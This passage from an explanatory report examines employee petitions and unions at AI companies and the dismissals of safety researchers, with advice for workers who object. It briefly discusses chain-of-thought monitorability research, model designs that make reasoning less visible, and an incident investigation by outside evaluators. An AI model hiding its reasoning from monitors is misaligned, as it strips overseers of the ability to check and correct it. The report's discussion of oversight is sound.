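The open letters probably deserve only part of the credit. According to The Intercept, objections from Google's privacy team in late 2018 were decisive. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying what people in China searched for on a website Google owned there, without telling the privacy team. When the team complained, Google made the engineers stop using the data, which they needed to build the app. The US vice-president, Mike Pence, had also publicly called on Google to drop Dragonfly, human rights groups were campaigning against it, and Google still needed the Chinese government's approval.

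The publicity may have made it harder for executives to dismiss the privacy team, but the team's specific complaint seems to have done more to stop Dragonfly than the 700 signatures did. This is consistent with the evidence on internal warnings.

### OpenAI's staff bring back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, 505 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's former president, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Employees Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023). One signer, board member Ilya Sutskever, said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

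The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Bunt w OpenAI* that the company had 700 employees, so about 72% had signed by then. The share eventually reached 95%, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman returned as chief executive that Wednesday, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Investors, including Microsoft, had also been pressing for his return, but pressure from the staff was probably the deciding factor. The board had told them on Sunday night that he was not coming back, and it reversed that decision within about two days of the letter. Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, and if they had accepted, the directors would have had almost no company left to oversee. The directors gave in even though, according to the letter, the board had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent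 with its mission.

OpenAI employees showed the strongest staff leverage in the AI industry when they forced out the company's directors, but they did not use it to slow anything down. The nonprofit board existed partly to restrain the company if its business interests conflicted with its mission. Removing the directors weakened the main check on the chief executive, who now makes the final decision on releases.

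The dispute was about more than safety, though. Early reports linked Altman's dismissal to worries about the safety of AI development, but later ones suggested that the directors thought he had misled them. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

Some of the people most worried about safety appear not to have signed. Transformer names Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, although Leike called on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by the following May, and the company had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner. When almost everyone signs a petition, the few who don't are easy to notice. Some of the later signers may have joined mainly because so many colleagues had, as Granovetter's threshold model would predict.

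### Amazon's anonymous thousand

In November 2025, Amazon employees sent their chief executive an open letter that was more directly about speed. They warned that the company's "warp-speed" approach to AI would harm democracy, jobs and the climate. They wanted Amazon to power its data centres with clean energy, to keep its AI out of violence, surveillance and mass deportation, and to set up working groups in which ordinary employees would help decide how the company used AI.

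The 1,000 or so signers, all anonymous, made up about 0.3% of Amazon's roughly 350,000 office staff. They did not threaten to stop work or leave. Amazon had announced 14,000 office job cuts the month before, so a threat to leave might not have worried it much. The company defended its climate record, and there is no sign that it slowed its AI plans in response.

The group behind the letter, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, had more success in 2019. More than 8,700 employees signed that year's letter by name. One day before a planned walkout, Amazon announced a pledge to reach net-zero carbon by 2040. The 2019 campaign had a narrower subject, a set walkout date, and over eight times as many signers as the later letter. It is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered most, and Amazon may already have been preparing the pledge.

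### Google's military contracts and the DeepMind union

In early 2026 Google employees tried to repeat their success with Maven by signing an open letter with OpenAI staff. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked both companies to keep the limits on military AI that Anthropic had refused to give up. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon when the letter appeared, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both later signed contracts with the Pentagon.

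More than 600 Google employees also signed a letter against a company deal that lets the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", Mint reported. Google went ahead with the deal. The signers were about 0.3% of its parent company's staff, compared with nearly 5% for Maven, although a larger petition might also have failed. After Anthropic refused similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products, an example that Google's executives did not have to worry about in 2018.

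Google also kept Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon to provide AI and cloud services to the Israeli government. In 2024, it fired 28 employees who protested against the contract, according to The National.

Staff at Google DeepMind in London turned to a union after petitions like these failed. In May 2026 the company refused to recognise the unions voluntarily, but agreed to meet them through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. It told staff the talks could lead to a formal vote within months, according to the Croatian news site tportal in *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. The Communication Workers Union saw the talks as a forced concession, while DeepMind called them the standard next step.

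The talks failed, and the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November. According to Bot Mutiny, the application covers about 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Steinhorn, writing on 1 December, put the figure at 1,200 and expected a vote soon. The union needs a majority of the votes cast, and organisers hope more than half the office will vote. If just over 600 of the 1,200 voted, about 300 votes would be enough. The company would then have to negotiate with the union, but managers would still not know how many people would join a strike.

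So far the campaign has won talks and perhaps a ballot. It has not ended any contracts, and it is not known to have delayed any releases.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several rival AI companies published a joint statement. The full text is on the statement's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

It begins with the premise that AI could make the future much better, though this is not guaranteed. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that AI advances faster than people can understand or control it. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Every company and country is under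 pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

The signers' one request is for the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers do not ask any company to pause or slow down now, or to delay a particular model. They also set no deadline and no test for when a slowdown should begin. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted the option of one, with support from a third party when the time came.

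#### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signers on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Anthropic had the most (533), followed by OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). The total reached 1,224 a day later, 1,293 when Financial Express published *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison.

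By the autumn, 1,386 people had signed, about 82% of them on or before the day of publication. The organisers had evidently collected most of the names in private, which meant few people had to go first in public.

The reports by Nolan, ABC7 and The Next Web do not explain how the organisers checked the names. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name but that the organisers preferred to list him as Roon. They therefore knew who he was, but that does not show how they checked the 267 anonymous signers. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" were more open about their checks.

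On the evening of 28 July, someone compared the signatures with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn. According to the results, which thezvi published, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operations had signed, or about 4% across the three. The OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang later guessed well above that, at 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. Even if all 1,386 signers had worked for those three companies, they would have been only about 5% of the staff. Wang may have been thinking mainly of researchers, whereas the LinkedIn figures also include sales and support staff. The signers included a recruiter and an account executive as well as people who train models.

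A much higher share of senior leaders signed. Anthropic's signers included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed later. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

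#### How much pressure it put on the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement almost immediately. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to CNN, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the effort, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

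The endorsements were quick because the companies mostly agreed already. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to pause together. According to Axios, Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. In the Maven letter, staff demanded that their employer give something up, but *Pacing the Frontier* was closer to a joint appeal by employees and executives to the government. It is therefore weak evidence that staff can make an AI company do something it doesn't want to.

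Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, raised a related objection. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. This is a fair criticism of some of the executives who signed, since Amodei can delay Anthropic's models and later did, but not of a research engineer who has no say in the schedule. The signers would answer that if one company stopped, its rivals would continue. Other critics asked why China would wait if American companies did, or suspected the big developers of using safety to keep smaller competitors out.

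Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the statement was too soft. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse but begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. thezvi also wanted stronger language but thought the wording was masterful. The statement separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, used "pace" instead of "pause", and avoided spelling out the worst dangers.

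That let people with very different views sign. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another signer from OpenAI was against stopping at all. Sutskever warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". If the government ever builds the tools, the signers may disagree about when to use them.

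#### The petition with "nearly 400" OpenAI signers

In October, the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed said that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to NDTV. NDTV does not name the petition, but it was very probably *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI employees made up 29% of that petition's first-day signers, and if that share held, about 400 of the final 1,386 signers worked there. The month also matches, and Wang, one of the three researchers, had signed it.

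If it was the same petition, the description overstates it. Those employees had asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible later, which is a much easier request to sign.

#### What followed

Some members of Congress took up the statement. Ted Lieu connected it to a proposed "kill switch" bill for AI. Gottheimer (2026) backed the request on 4 August in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules, especially on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. At a meeting with President Trump in September, technology executives agreed to a voluntary code of conduct, which is much less than an international effort to control the pace of AI.

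The signers may have had more influence on one another. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A worried engineer can now quote the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta to her manager, whereas before July she could not be sure they shared her concern.

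Jacob Coxon, who signed the statement, had resigned from Anthropic by mid-September, and Sofia Liguori, another signer, had left Google DeepMind in protest by December. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, also signed, and two months later she explained why OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Nothing suggests that the statement caused any of this. The companies' pauses after July followed their own safety incidents, so they are not evidence that the statement worked either.

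### Eight campaigns side by side

| Campaign | Demand | Signers and share of staff | Leverage | Company's response | Credit to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End a drone-video contract; never build weapons | About 4,000; nearly 5% | Publicity, a dozen resignations | Contract not renewed; pledge on weapons, dropped in 2025 | Large |
| Google "air gap", 2018 | Not to build a security feature | Nine engineers | They were the ones who would build it | Feature postponed or reduced | Nearly all, if the reports are right |
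| Dragonfly, 2018 | Openness, then cancellation | About 1,400, then over 700; under 2% | Publicity, some resignations | Project ended | Shared with the privacy team, politicians and campaigners |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Altman back, board out | Over 700; about 95% | Job offers from Microsoft | Altman back in five days | Large, shared with investors |
| Amazon, 2025 | Clean energy, limits on use, a say for staff | Over 1,000, all anonymous; about 0.3% of office staff | Little | Company defended its record | None known |
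| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Refuse classified military use | Over 600; about 0.3% | Little that staff used | Deal went ahead | None known |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | Recognition, an ethics body, a right to refuse work | Hundreds on petitions; 98% of voting CWU members | Possible research strikes | Refused recognition, agreed to talks | Talks, perhaps a ballot |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government support for tools to slow AI | 1,134 at first, later 1,386; about 4% at three companies | Senior signers | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Public attention; no known delay |

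### What might explain the results

The share of staff who sign seems to matter less than organisers might expect. OpenAI's employees won after 95% of them signed, but Google dropped Maven after fewer than 5% of its staff signed and ended Dragonfly after fewer than 2% did. The nine engineers who had an effect at Google were a far smaller share of their company than the signers of Amazon's petition, which looks weak because it had so few names.

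The nine engineers and OpenAI's staff had scarce skills, which supports the argument that people who are hard to replace have more power. However, DeepMind's researchers are also hard to replace, and Google has ignored their petitions. Scarce skills seem to help when workers are ready to withhold them. The nine engineers had already refused to do the work, and OpenAI's staff had another employer ready to hire them. A petition from equally valuable workers is much easier to ignore if they are expected to stay and keep working.

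Every campaign that clearly succeeded had a narrow demand. Google could end a contract or postpone a feature, and everyone would know whether it had. Amazon's signers, by contrast, wanted changes to energy, layoffs, surveillance and management. But the narrow demand in the 2026 Pentagon dispute failed, so a narrow demand seems helpful but not sufficient. *Pacing the Frontier* also shows that a demand can be narrow without asking the company to change anything.

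Press attention explains little about which campaigns succeeded, because nearly all of them got plenty of it, including those that failed. It did matter to the Dragonfly campaign, because most employees would not have known about the project without The Intercept's reporting. A worker trying to stop an unannounced release could find that most of her colleagues do not know about it, and telling them may break the company's rules.

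OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within a day because their executives agreed with it. But executives' agreement does not reliably predict how a company will respond to demands that require it to give up more. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had sided with Anthropic over military AI, and Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway.

How much a company stood to lose by giving in fits the results better than any of these explanations. Maven was a small contract, and Dragonfly had no customers yet. In 2023 OpenAI's directors faced losing nearly the whole company if they refused. By 2026 Google had seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic, so it had more to lose by giving in to staff, who were threatening nothing new. This explanation came from looking at the results of these eight cases, so we cannot also use them to test it.

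Past campaigns offer some hope to a group that wants two more weeks of safety tests, because a short delay usually costs much less than a lost contract. But the group would have little time, and companies have often responded slowly. Google took about two months to answer the Maven letter and almost a year to say that it had ended Dragonfly. DeepMind's staff had waited nearly seven months for a ballot. Of these groups, only OpenAI's staff got a result within days, and almost all of them had threatened to leave. A petition against a launch ten days away would probably need support from the people who have to carry out the launch.

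### Campaigns nobody hears about

Eight campaigns are a small sample, and five of them involved Google. Google's staff had an unusually strong tradition of arguing with management, so a similar petition at a bank or a small start-up might go differently. Dragonfly was the only case in which staff tried to stop a named product before launch, and they objected to censorship, which more testing would not have fixed.

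These are also the campaigns that became famous. If 12 people sign a petition and the organiser needed 50, she will probably delete it, and none of them has much reason to tell a journalist. DeepMind's management ignored two petitions, and outsiders know about them because an employee mentioned them to The National while explaining the union drive. There may be many more failures like these, in which case collective pressure works less often than the table suggests.

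Collective pressure can succeed without leaving a record, as internal warnings can. A manager who hears that her engineers are drafting a petition may postpone the release before anyone signs it. The nine Google engineers protested in early 2018, but the public learned of it only in June, when people familiar with the dispute described it to Bloomberg.

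## What workers who object risk, and why many stay silent

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all forbid retaliation against staff who raise concerns, but workers deciding whether to object need to know how far they can rely on that promise. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been pressing it to keep its models open to outside scrutiny. The researchers believe the dismissals were punishment, while OpenAI says it was enforcing its rules on sensitive information.

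### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the notes a model writes while working through a problem. They argued that companies should keep these notes readable because the notes offer a rare view of how an AI system makes decisions. Jasmine Wang, a co-author, was a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team.

All three were outspoken. While employed at OpenAI, Balesni had said publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. According to thezvi, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so.

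*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In the summer, some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that companies should avoid these designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed his group's proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

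Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He had also complained inside the company that METR would not get enough access.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The three researchers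 and Greenblatt all deny being the source of the story.

In posts and interviews, the researchers have described the reasons they heard. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) also reported those reasons.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
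|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

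All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

OpenAI has explained the dismissals only briefly in public. On 1 October it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it spoke of a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement to NPR, carried by KJZZ, it said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved app but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself a problem. OpenAI has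 played down two of the reasons the researchers say they heard, but has not said publicly what the more serious breach was.

The researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had talked to board members and top executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget. They asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers keep talking to others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

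A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. thezvi said OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and suggested that publishing clear, good rules on outside contacts would be an early test. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements to place assessors in the company in November. However, a safety researcher quoted by Boise State Public Radio said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the internal chat.

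Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, requesting answers by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed workers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). In December, Wiblin could still say only that OpenAI alleged a bigger breach of trust but would not specify it.

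Wiblin thinks the original reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person although the meetings took place at the same time. The differences are weaker evidence than he suggests, because an inquiry that searches several people's phones and accounts may find a different breach by each of them. A company worried about leaks also has an obvious reason to hold the meetings simultaneously. The lack of a written explanation is harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have privately told each researcher in writing what the breach was, although its lawyers may have advised against this before a possible lawsuit.

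Balesni himself has offered a more innocent explanation. Part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Whichever explanation is right, colleagues deciding whether to speak to an auditor might still be frightened. Korbak says people still at OpenAI have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, so his account is weak evidence of how many feel that way.

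### The executive who opposed adult mode

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had told colleagues the feature could harm users. She also doubted that OpenAI could reliably block child-exploitation material or keep adult content away from teenagers.

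OpenAI said it dismissed Beiermeister for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the allegation false. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. They concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation, and argue that this sends a message to everyone still at the company.

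OpenAI postponed adult mode from December 2025 to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Beiermeister had lost her job two months before the company adopted a position close to hers. It is unclear whether her objections contributed to the decision, since staff and investors had reportedly been uneasy about the feature too.

Beiermeister's case is harder for an outsider to judge than those of the three researchers. The researchers and OpenAI disagree about conversations with auditors, and the public knows roughly what those conversations were for. The accusation against Beiermeister concerned her treatment of a colleague, so evidence about the dangers of adult mode would not help settle it.

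### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, the researcher who had warned its board about Chinese spying, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, accusing both of leaking information. At the time, nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security. He said he had removed anything sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for comment, and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI then. He also said OpenAI had already formally warned him for sending his security memo to board members, and later told him the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. *OpenAI 8 The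 Right to Warn*, a commentary on the interview, rightly qualified his account with "at least according to Leopold".

Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's. Both men worked on safety, and both say they removed the secrets from a document before showing it to an outsider. Aschenbrenner relied on what colleagues usually did, and the 2026 letter also appealed to working norms. Unwritten norms protect workers poorly because the company can later deny that they existed.

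thezvi raised the possibility that the earlier case influenced the later one. Aschenbrenner was able to repeat exactly what OpenAI had accused him of, and the details made the company look worse. If that is why OpenAI gave so little explanation in 2026, the publicity that helped Aschenbrenner has made later dismissals harder to judge. This is a guess, but other companies' lawyers may well have drawn the same lesson.

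### Why outsiders can seldom tell retaliation from discipline

The timing of a dismissal is the most obvious clue to whether it was retaliation, but it's a poor one for safety staff. If an accountant complains once in ten years and loses her job the following week, the timing suggests retaliation. Someone whose job is to find problems with launches may object every month, so she will have objected recently whenever the company dismisses her, whatever the reason.

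Safety staff also have more chances to break the rules on handling information. Korbak's job required him to talk to outside investigators about one of the most sensitive events in the company's history. Engineers who never talk to outsiders have no opportunity to break the rules on which apps to use for those conversations. A high rate of dismissals among safety researchers could therefore mean that the company punishes critics, or that critics do work that gives them more chances to break the rules.

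A better test is how the company treats other people who did the same thing. Suppose 40 employees used self-deleting messages with outsiders, ten of them had publicly criticised the company, and it dismisses three, all critics. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance of choosing only critics would be about 1%. That would be strong grounds for suspicion, although the critics' messages might have been more sensitive. Only the company knows how many people broke the rule and what it did about them, and it has several reasons not to publish this, including the privacy of the other 37.

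The dismissed worker is similarly restricted. Publishing her document might prove that it contained no secrets, but it would be a new breach if the company considers the document confidential.

A company can also fire a critic both because she broke a rule and because her managers wanted her gone. A manager who is tired of her criticism may look harder for a violation and find a real one. It then helps to ask whether a popular colleague would have kept his job after the same mistake. A court can investigate this by demanding files and questioning managers, but journalists usually have to rely on statements from the two sides and whatever someone leaks.

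These three cases all come from one company and were unusual enough to make the news, so nobody can estimate the general risk from them. Many people have objected and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning while working at Anthropic, and hundreds of OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which their company endorsed. Most of them took less risk than Korbak and Balesni, who were in regular contact with an outsider about unreleased technology.

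### What AI staff say about their channels

There is little good survey data on how ordinary staff at AI companies see the risk of objecting. AIWI heard from many insiders who did not know or understand their company's reporting system, but its interviews can't be used to estimate how common this is across the industry. Companies could provide better data by surveying all their staff and publishing the results.

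The share of signers who withhold their names is a rough measure of how safe people feel. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter withheld their names. About half the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" did so in early 2026, as did 24% of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* made no demand of the signers' own employers, and several of those employers' chief scientists put their names to it. People seem more likely to withhold their names when a letter criticises their employer. The comparison leaves out people too frightened to sign even anonymously, and some signers may withhold their names to avoid attention from strangers online.

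A useful survey would ask workers whether they had seen a safety problem in the past year and, if so, whether they told anyone, what happened to the release, and how the company treated them afterwards. An outside body should run it and publish the response rate for each team. If only 20% of a safety team replies, the other 80% may be content, busy or afraid to put anything in writing, and the company could misread their silence.

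### Retaliation in other workplaces

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, regularly surveys thousands of American employees across many industries. It asks those who have reported misconduct whether they suffered retaliation. About a fifth said yes in 2013, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020.

Changes in managers' behavior probably don't fully explain the almost fourfold rise in reported retaliation over seven years. People may have come to count more things as retaliation, and the mix of respondents may have changed. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as retaliation, from dismissal to a manager no longer inviting them to meetings, and nobody checks their account against the manager's. Still, the surveys show that many people who report misconduct feel they are treated worse afterwards.

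The numbers are different in studies of people who have taken their concerns further. In 2013 the British charity Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich examined 1,000 calls to the charity's advice line. About 15% of the callers said their employer had dismissed them. Far more, 60%, said management had not responded at all, and 74% said nobody had done anything about the wrongdoing. People seldom call an advice line when a conversation with their manager has gone well, so these figures probably make internal reporting look worse than it is.

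In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large US companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and were publicly named, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The finding covers a few dozen people in the most serious disputes.

An engineer who asks her manager for two more weeks of tests is much safer than someone who exposes a fraud in the newspapers. None of the three studies covered AI companies, and most of the reports they covered concerned problems such as theft, harassment or false accounts. A frontier developer may hesitate to lose a researcher whom a rival would hire within a week, but a contractor who labels data doesn't have that protection.

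Dismissal also hurts some workers much more than others, and those who stay quiet may have more to lose. Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund. But a dismissed engineer on an American H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, and anyone with unvested shares may lose most of what they expected to earn.

### How many people would report, and how many do

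People also overestimate their own courage. The psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested this at a university in Amsterdam for *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012).

The experiment tested what students would do when asked to recruit friends for a dangerous study. A stern experimenter told each student about an invented study of sensory deprivation, in which people had been cut off from sight and sound. He said that participants had panicked and hallucinated, and that some had asked to stop but had not been allowed to. He now wanted to repeat the study with students. He asked the student to write a message persuading friends to volunteer, using words like "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the dangers. He then left the room, where there were forms for reporting the study to the university's research ethics committee and a box to post them in.

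The researchers described the situation to a separate group of 138 students and asked what they would do.

| | Predicted for themselves (138 students) | Actually did (149 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 9.4% |

The share of people who said they would report was about seven times the share who actually did. Personality tests did little to distinguish those who reported from those who obeyed.

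We can't infer from the experiment what share of AI engineers would report a dangerous launch, because the participants were students who had a few minutes to decide, took orders from a stranger and knew nothing about the subject. An engineer has weeks to think and may have a professional duty to speak, but she could also lose her salary, her visa and friends on the team, which the students did not risk. The gap between prediction and behaviour is the finding most likely to apply to engineers too. If 90% of staff say in a survey that they would report a skipped safety test, their company should not assume that 90% will. An employee who feels sure she would report one would be wise to decide in advance exactly what she will do and when.

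### Beliefs that keep people quiet

People can stay silent without anyone threatening them. For an earlier article, James Detert and Amy Edmondson had interviewed nearly 200 people at a leading technology company, and about half said it was not safe to speak up. Many had kept back ordinary suggestions for improvement as well as bad news. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), which combined interviews with surveys of other working adults, they identified five beliefs behind this:

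- The boss will take criticism of a project as criticism of herself.
- You need solid data or a solution before you say anything.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

Detert and Edmondson argue that people learn these rules from earlier experience with authority, sometimes long before their current job, and apply them without checking whether they fit. Belief in these rules helped predict who stayed silent even after accounting for other influences. A kind and open manager may therefore still hear nothing, because her staff are following rules they learned from somebody else.

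Each belief is sometimes correct, which makes it hard to give up. But waiting for solid data is particularly harmful before an AI release. The testers who felt that a GPT-4o update was "slightly off" had no measurements to support them, and a tester who believed in waiting for solid data would have said nothing. The belief about going over the boss's head matters too, because using a hotline or writing to the board means doing that.

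The surveys asked people about their own beliefs and silence, so the link between them may partly reflect pessimistic people answering both sets of questions negatively. The research also dealt mostly with everyday problems at work. Someone who thinks a product could kill people might overcome a belief that stops her from criticising a sales plan. Managers can still apply this research with little effort. A launch reviewer who asks each person "what worries you most, even if you can't prove it?" relieves them of the need for solid data and the fear of embarrassing the boss, whereas an anonymous hotline does neither.

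### Precautions before speaking up

A worker who plans to object should first find out what information she may share and with whom. The three OpenAI researchers say they followed the norms, but the company says they broke clear policies. If the written rules don't cover outside assessors or personal messaging apps, she can ask the compliance team in advance.

She should also get permission in writing, even when a senior person has already agreed in conversation. The message can be short:

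> You said this morning that I may discuss the monitoring proposal with Dana at the auditing firm. I will send her the attached two pages by company email on Thursday. They contain no model designs or test data. Please confirm that this is all right, or tell me what to remove.

This names the document, the recipient and the channel, all of which could be disputed. It also gives the company a chance to object before anything leaves the company. If she makes a mistake, such as opening an email not meant for her, she should report it in writing the same day. If she has access she no longer needs, she should keep asking until someone removes it, and note the dates.

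One drawback of the approved channel is that the company can read it. Korbak is right that self-deleting messages protect people if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the record that could show a worker shared nothing secret. For conversations that are part of her job, that record is probably worth more to her than the privacy. Once she knows of an investigation, she should not delete messages or change their settings, since this can look like hiding evidence.

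A worker who objects is safer getting legal advice before she takes any company documents, including by forwarding them to a personal account or photographing a screen. Copying files may give the company valid grounds to fire her, whatever its real motive, and the law protects only some disclosures. A lawyer can tell her which records she may keep and how to describe those she doesn't have so that a regulator can request them.

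It is best for a worker to see a lawyer who is independent of the company before she first complains in writing, while she can still choose what to say and to whom. In the same meeting, she can ask what to do if security staff want to see her personal phone, because refusing may itself lead to dismissal and she will have only a few minutes to decide. If the company dismisses her, she should ask for the reasons in writing and have the lawyer read any exit agreement before she signs it.

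## What the law protects

Most whistleblower protection in the United States depends on whether the company has broken a law, so a lawyer will probably ask about that first. A company that gives its testers four days instead of ten may not have broken any. The signers of the Right to Warn letter complained about this gap in 2024, and it remains the biggest one in the law.

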